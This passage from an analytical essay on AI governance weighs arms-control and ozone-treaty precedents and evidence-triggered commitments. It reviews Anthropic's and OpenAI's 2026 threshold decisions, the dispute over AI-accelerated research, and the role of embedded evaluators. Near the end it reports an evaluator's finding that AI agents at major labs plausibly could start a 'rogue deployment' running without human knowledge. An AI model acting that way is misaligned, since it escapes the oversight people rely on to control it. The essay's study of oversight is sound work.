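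Benedick also warns against exaggeration. After the hot summer of 1988, some campaigners presented climate catastrophe as imminent, and they lost credibility when the next summers were more normal. People who justify AI rules by predicting superintelligence in a particular year could lose credibility in the same way if it doesn't arrive by then.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

In the AI debate, Amodei uses arms control as a precedent and Bommasani uses the IPCC. The New Indian Express's article on AI's speed rejects the arms control comparison because AI training is much harder to observe than missiles. Fisher and Severini's account of why people disagree about AI casts doubt on the IPCC comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has a precise model of AI catastrophe applies to both, whereas ozone scientists in 1987 had a chemical mechanism to test, even though their forecasts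 were poor.

Disputes about AI most resemble the test-ban talks when they concern measurement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on its assumptions, much as the count of earthquakes depended on which stations were included. But the Soviet and American scientists could examine the same recordings, while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

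The talks also show the danger of basing a treaty limit on a proxy. In 1960 both superpowers were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Because of differences in rock, that magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness, but it is harder to correct because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, whereas seismologists could measure the effect of the unchanging rock once and adjust the limit.

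Under the 1963 partial test ban, rivals restricted the nuclear tests they could observe and left the rest for later. The treaty reduced fallout, but weapons development continued underground. Similarly, a limit on public AI releases alone, which is close to what Musk proposed, could reduce misuse but allow research inside the companies to continue.

As with CFCs, a few companies lead the AI industry, so a small group could begin to limit it. The Montreal Protocol's review clause would also be easy to copy. California's SB 53 already has a weaker version of it, and some AI companies tie their own precautions to test results.

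The use of substitutes would be much harder to copy in AI. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold, but buyers of frontier AI want its capability, which is also a large part of what makes it dangerous. Some narrower practices do have substitutes. For example, a developer can keep people in charge of building its next model instead of leaving the work to AI, but this may be slower, and a rival could take advantage of the delay.

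AI may also change too quickly for the ozone treaty's timetable. The treaty's first review came three years after the signing, and later ones could be four years apart. That schedule might suit Narayanan and Kapoor, but for Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast is 2027, a first review in 2029 would come too late. A review every three months would suit Lifland's group better and would require little more than some extra meetings from people with longer timelines, provided testers could produce new evidence that often.

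## Can commitments that depend on future evidence replace agreement now?

Regular reviews set dates for looking at new evidence, but people can still disagree about what to do with it. They can decide that in advance with a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a stated step if a stated event or test result (the *trigger*) occurs. Dean Ball made a personal one when he promised to change his position on AI regulation if models learned to correct their own mistakes.

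People with opposite forecasts can accept the same commitment if it takes effect only when certain evidence appears. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year gets protection when it arrives, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects never to have to act on the commitment. This idea was first seriously tested in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had reached one of its own thresholds.

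### Trigger, test, response and judge

Such a promise needs a trigger, a test, a required response and a judge. Suppose, for example, that developers worry about a model that can break into well-defended company networks without human help. That ability is the trigger. In the test, the model attacks 20 realistic copies of such networks, and five break-ins count as proof. The required response is to restrict the model to vetted security firms for six months while everyone else repairs their software. The judge is an outside laboratory that the developer cannot dismiss.

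Suppose also that the restriction costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. Restricting every new model without a test would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 10%. A worrier who puts the chance at 60% would want to restrict them all, and a sceptic who puts it at 1% would refuse.

Now suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the commitment is worth, in billions of dollars,

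*p* × 0.9 × (10 − 1) − (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 1.

The first part is the net saving when the test catches a dangerous model, and the second is the cost of false alarms. The sceptic expects to gain about $30 million. The worrier expects to gain $4.84 billion, only slightly less than the $5 billion from restricting every model, so both can accept the promise. The promise lowers the break-even point from 10% to about 0.6%.

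The agreement depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, the sceptic would expect to lose nearly $120 million and would refuse. Improving the test could then produce an agreement even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

Whether the promise holds also depends on why the sceptic signed. A sceptic who would want to restrict a model that proved dangerous has a reason to keep the promise. One who signed only because the trigger seemed impossible, like the executive who supported compulsory testing because they believed every model would pass, will look for a way out when the trigger occurs. A company that always believed in the danger can also want a way out if keeping the promise has become more expensive.

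### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known conditional commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy listed capability levels and the protection each required. Anthropic would pause if it could not provide that protection.

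Anthropic (2026) announced a new version without the pledge to pause on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) adds that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

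Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on explanation. It provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and outside review of those reports. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix lists commitments that concern competitors.

People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and said to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true if the staff believed in the promise and paid less attention to the exception,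 but a rival or a government deciding whether to rely on the promise should have given the exception more weight.

The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives Anthropic credit for abandoning the commitment openly, which its author considers better than breaking it silently or rewriting it just before releasing a model that would have violated it. The author also suspects that Anthropic was already deciding case by case whether its own arguments for a release seemed reasonable.

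Anthropic cited competition as its reason, not a finding that the danger was smaller or further away. In the invented example, if a six-month restriction handed $12 billion of business to rivals, the developer would lose by keeping its promise even if it were certain of the danger and cared about all $10 billion of the damage. A rival's model might then do the damage anyway. A commitment that bound every frontier developer could solve this problem, but more evidence about the danger would not.

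### What OpenAI did when Astra reached "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for several dangerous capabilities. Its cybersecurity levels include High and, above it, Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High, a classification it made as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls, Reuters reported.

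On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

This is the better record of the two. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the capability, and then declared that its own flagship model had reached the threshold. But most customers could still use the model, so the restrictions took away much less of its commercial value than a pause would have. OpenAI was also its own judge. The case is evidence that a company may keep a commitment when it can still sell the product while complying, but Anthropic's old pledge would have required a far greater sacrifice.

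But OpenAI's first Critical model came only about seven months after its first High one, which left little time to build stronger safeguards.

### Has Anthropic's research crossed its own line?

The most disputed trigger in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to hugobowne in *Autonomy Threat Models*, version 3.1 of the policy can be triggered in two ways. One is "the ability to substitute for an entire set of Research Scientists and Engineers" at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration (e.g., doubling)" in the pace of AI progress, if automated AI research is the cause. Most of the dispute is about the second.

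Within three months Anthropic went from denying that it had doubled its pace to declaring the threshold met.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast as before in October, mostly because of AI |
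| By 8 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus for investors | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | The company had met the threshold |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz. Zinner (2026) quotes the three later statements by Anthropic in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and concludes that the last two can both be true, although they appear to conflict. The system card was about one model, while in the prospectus Anthropic based its finding "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models.

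Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had reached her own interpretation before Anthropic's announcement. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed", according to Mowshowitz. METR was more cautious in its formal review, where it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so crossing the threshold was a warning and did not mean that disaster was close.

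### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

Version 3.1 counts only acceleration that comes from automation, so a company could double its pace without crossing the threshold. If progress is *A* times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share *s* of the change, one simple estimate of AI's own contribution is *A* to the power *s*. Lifland and colleagues used this method to convert METR's estimates of a doubling and an 80% share into a speed-up of 1.74 times from AI.

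| Overall acceleration | AI's assumed share | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.31 |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.41 |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.74 |
| 2 times | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.41 |

On METR's central estimates, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace by October. With a share of 80%, it would do so only when overall progress was about 2.4 times as fast as before. Cotra could answer that the true figures may be higher, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of three. Cotra could also answer that the policy gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration. The policy's "e.g." allows both that reading and a stricter one, and no measurement of Anthropic's research could settle which is right.

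People also dispute the overall figure. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord thinks the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other reasons, and that the scores were simply the part Anthropic did not redact. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for flaws using public data and ended up convinced by METR.

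Other measures are even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding tools must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

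Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would not be enough to determine how much faster progress had become, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of productivity, for example, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only about 40%, and doubling the pace would require quadrupling productivity. hugobowne notes that Anthropic also distinguishes productivity from the pace of progress.

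Simpler tests can no longer show which model crossed a threshold, because every new model nearly passes them. *wunan's Shortform* cites an earlier system card in which Anthropic said that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Anthropic also reported that the median heavy user felt twice as productive, but a commenter on the post doubted this because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic, in its February report, had not properly considered that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could replace the researchers. The second part of the threshold covers this possibility.

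OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones, although many of its staff use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic may be accelerating faster than OpenAI, or it may have been partly catching up. If a law applied the same threshold to both companies, Anthropic might have to take precautions while OpenAI did not, even if both had automated a similar amount of research.

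The old disagreement about an intelligence explosion has thus become a narrower dispute about baselines, shares and the meaning of an abbreviation. Ord's figure of 1.4 still implies substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, says he was seriously wrong. But the sides now disagree about whether the trigger has occurred, which the commitment was supposed to make easy to settle.

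### What happened after the announcement

Anthropic planned that by the time it met the threshold, its models would be much harder to steal and it would be monitoring everything happening inside its own AI development. Rodriguez says this meant security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. But when Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

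Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run, partly to protect the new model's weights. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker. The delay's purpose fits the promised response well, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company had reached the promised level of security or whether the threshold had caused the delay. A commitment to reach a set standard by a set date would have been easier to check than a plan to take serious steps.

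The delay also counts against the most cynical view of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's first prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run on its own. Still, on his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve this. The trigger therefore measures progress towards something Anthropic is trying to achieve, and Anthropic decides when that progress has gone too far.

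### How early should the warning come?

One remedy is to set the trigger well below the danger point. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes treating AI as very dangerous if it could triple the pace of a company's software progress. At that pace, the computation needed to train a given model would halve every four months if it had previously halved every 12. The early warning would come when the pace doubled, so that a company made three years' worth of progress in 18 months, and AI was plausibly the reason. Forethought acknowledges that if progress accelerates very suddenly, there may be little time between the warning and the danger point.

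How little can be worked out under a simple assumption. Suppose the speed-up itself doubles every *d* months, the danger point is a speed-up of 3, and the company needs *n* months to prepare. The trigger should then be no higher than

3 / 2^(*n*/*d*).

Suppose the company needs a year to strengthen its security. If the speed-up doubles every two years, a trigger of 2 is early enough, because it gives 14 months' warning. If it doubles every year, a trigger of 2 gives only seven months, so the trigger should be 1.5. If it doubles every six months, the formula gives a trigger of 0.75. A value of 1 means no speed-up, so preparation should have begun before AI made any measurable difference.

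Choosing a trigger therefore brings back some of the disagreement about timelines. People who expect slow progress can reasonably consider a speed-up of 2 a cautious trigger, while those who expect an intelligence explosion can just as reasonably consider it reckless. Measurement also takes up some of the warning time. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and under the fastest of these assumptions the speed-up would rise from 2 to 3 in only about 15 weeks.

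A late response can also lose the sceptic's support. In the example of the hacking model, if half the damage happened before the restriction took effect, the worrier's expected gain would fall from $4.84 billion to about $2.1 billion, and the sceptic would expect a small loss.

A series of triggers would help. Companies could start cheap, slow preparations such as better security once the speed-up reached a low threshold, and accept expensive restrictions only at a higher one. The sceptic would risk little from an early false alarm, and the worrier would not have to wait for obvious danger before work began. Some preparations have to be finished before the dangerous system exists, as Christiano argues about security, so tying them to a late trigger makes little sense.

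### Who could make the promises more reliable?

Embedded evaluators could measure a speed-up more quickly. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. In ETV Bharat, McCandlish argues that the more access reviewers have, the better they can point out situations like the acceleration METR found. Embedded evaluators could also notice a change between formal reports, which matters if the speed-up doubles within months.

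But these evaluators depend on the company's permission. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, and Mother Jones objects that they are far less independent. A bank cannot choose its regulator or send it away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Those ties may help evaluators understand what they see, but may also make it harder for them to announce that friends have broken a promise.

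Secrecy interferes less with judging whether a trigger has occurred than with explaining that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. A commitment could also give the evaluator an explicit right to publish a yes or no on whether the trigger had occurred. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that elected officials can check for themselves. A subpoena could let them see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

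One evaluator could also examine several companies in the same way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A common assessment makes it harder for a developer to gain an advantage by choosing an easier test. This matters because Anthropic's threshold does not bind Google, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

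Independent audits, such as those Illinois now requires every year, are better suited to checking whether a company did what it promised than to measuring the evidence that triggers the promise. An auditor may be unable to tell whether AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.7 or 2, but could find out whether a company restricted access, secured its weights or stopped a training run on the date it promised to. Yearly audits are too slow to serve as the warning, but they could make it embarrassing or illegal for a company to ignore one.

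Disclosure duties seem to have had some effect already. Anthropic reported in a document for investors that it had met its threshold, having revised its wording within days from "may imminently meet." A prospectus has to describe the company's risks, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties, but nobody has shown that the law prompted the statement. A similar duty to tell a safety regulator would cover companies that are not about to sell shares.

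Fixed review dates would limit when a company can rewrite its rules. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Some changes may have been improvements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic had replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more specific ones, which are usually easier to apply. But a company that can revise its thresholds at any time can also move one just before crossing it. It could instead promise that the version in force when it starts training a model will apply to that model until the next review. The Montreal Protocol's drafters used a similar approach, in which the planned cut would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it.

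A commitment also needs a rule for unclear evidence. With Astra, OpenAI began to act when it could not rule out the Critical level. If the same standard had applied to Anthropic's acceleration threshold, METR's finding about the July models would have required a response. Such a rule would burden sceptics with more false alarms. They might accept this when the response is a 14-day wait before a new model works on its successor, and refuse it when the response is a pause of unknown length.
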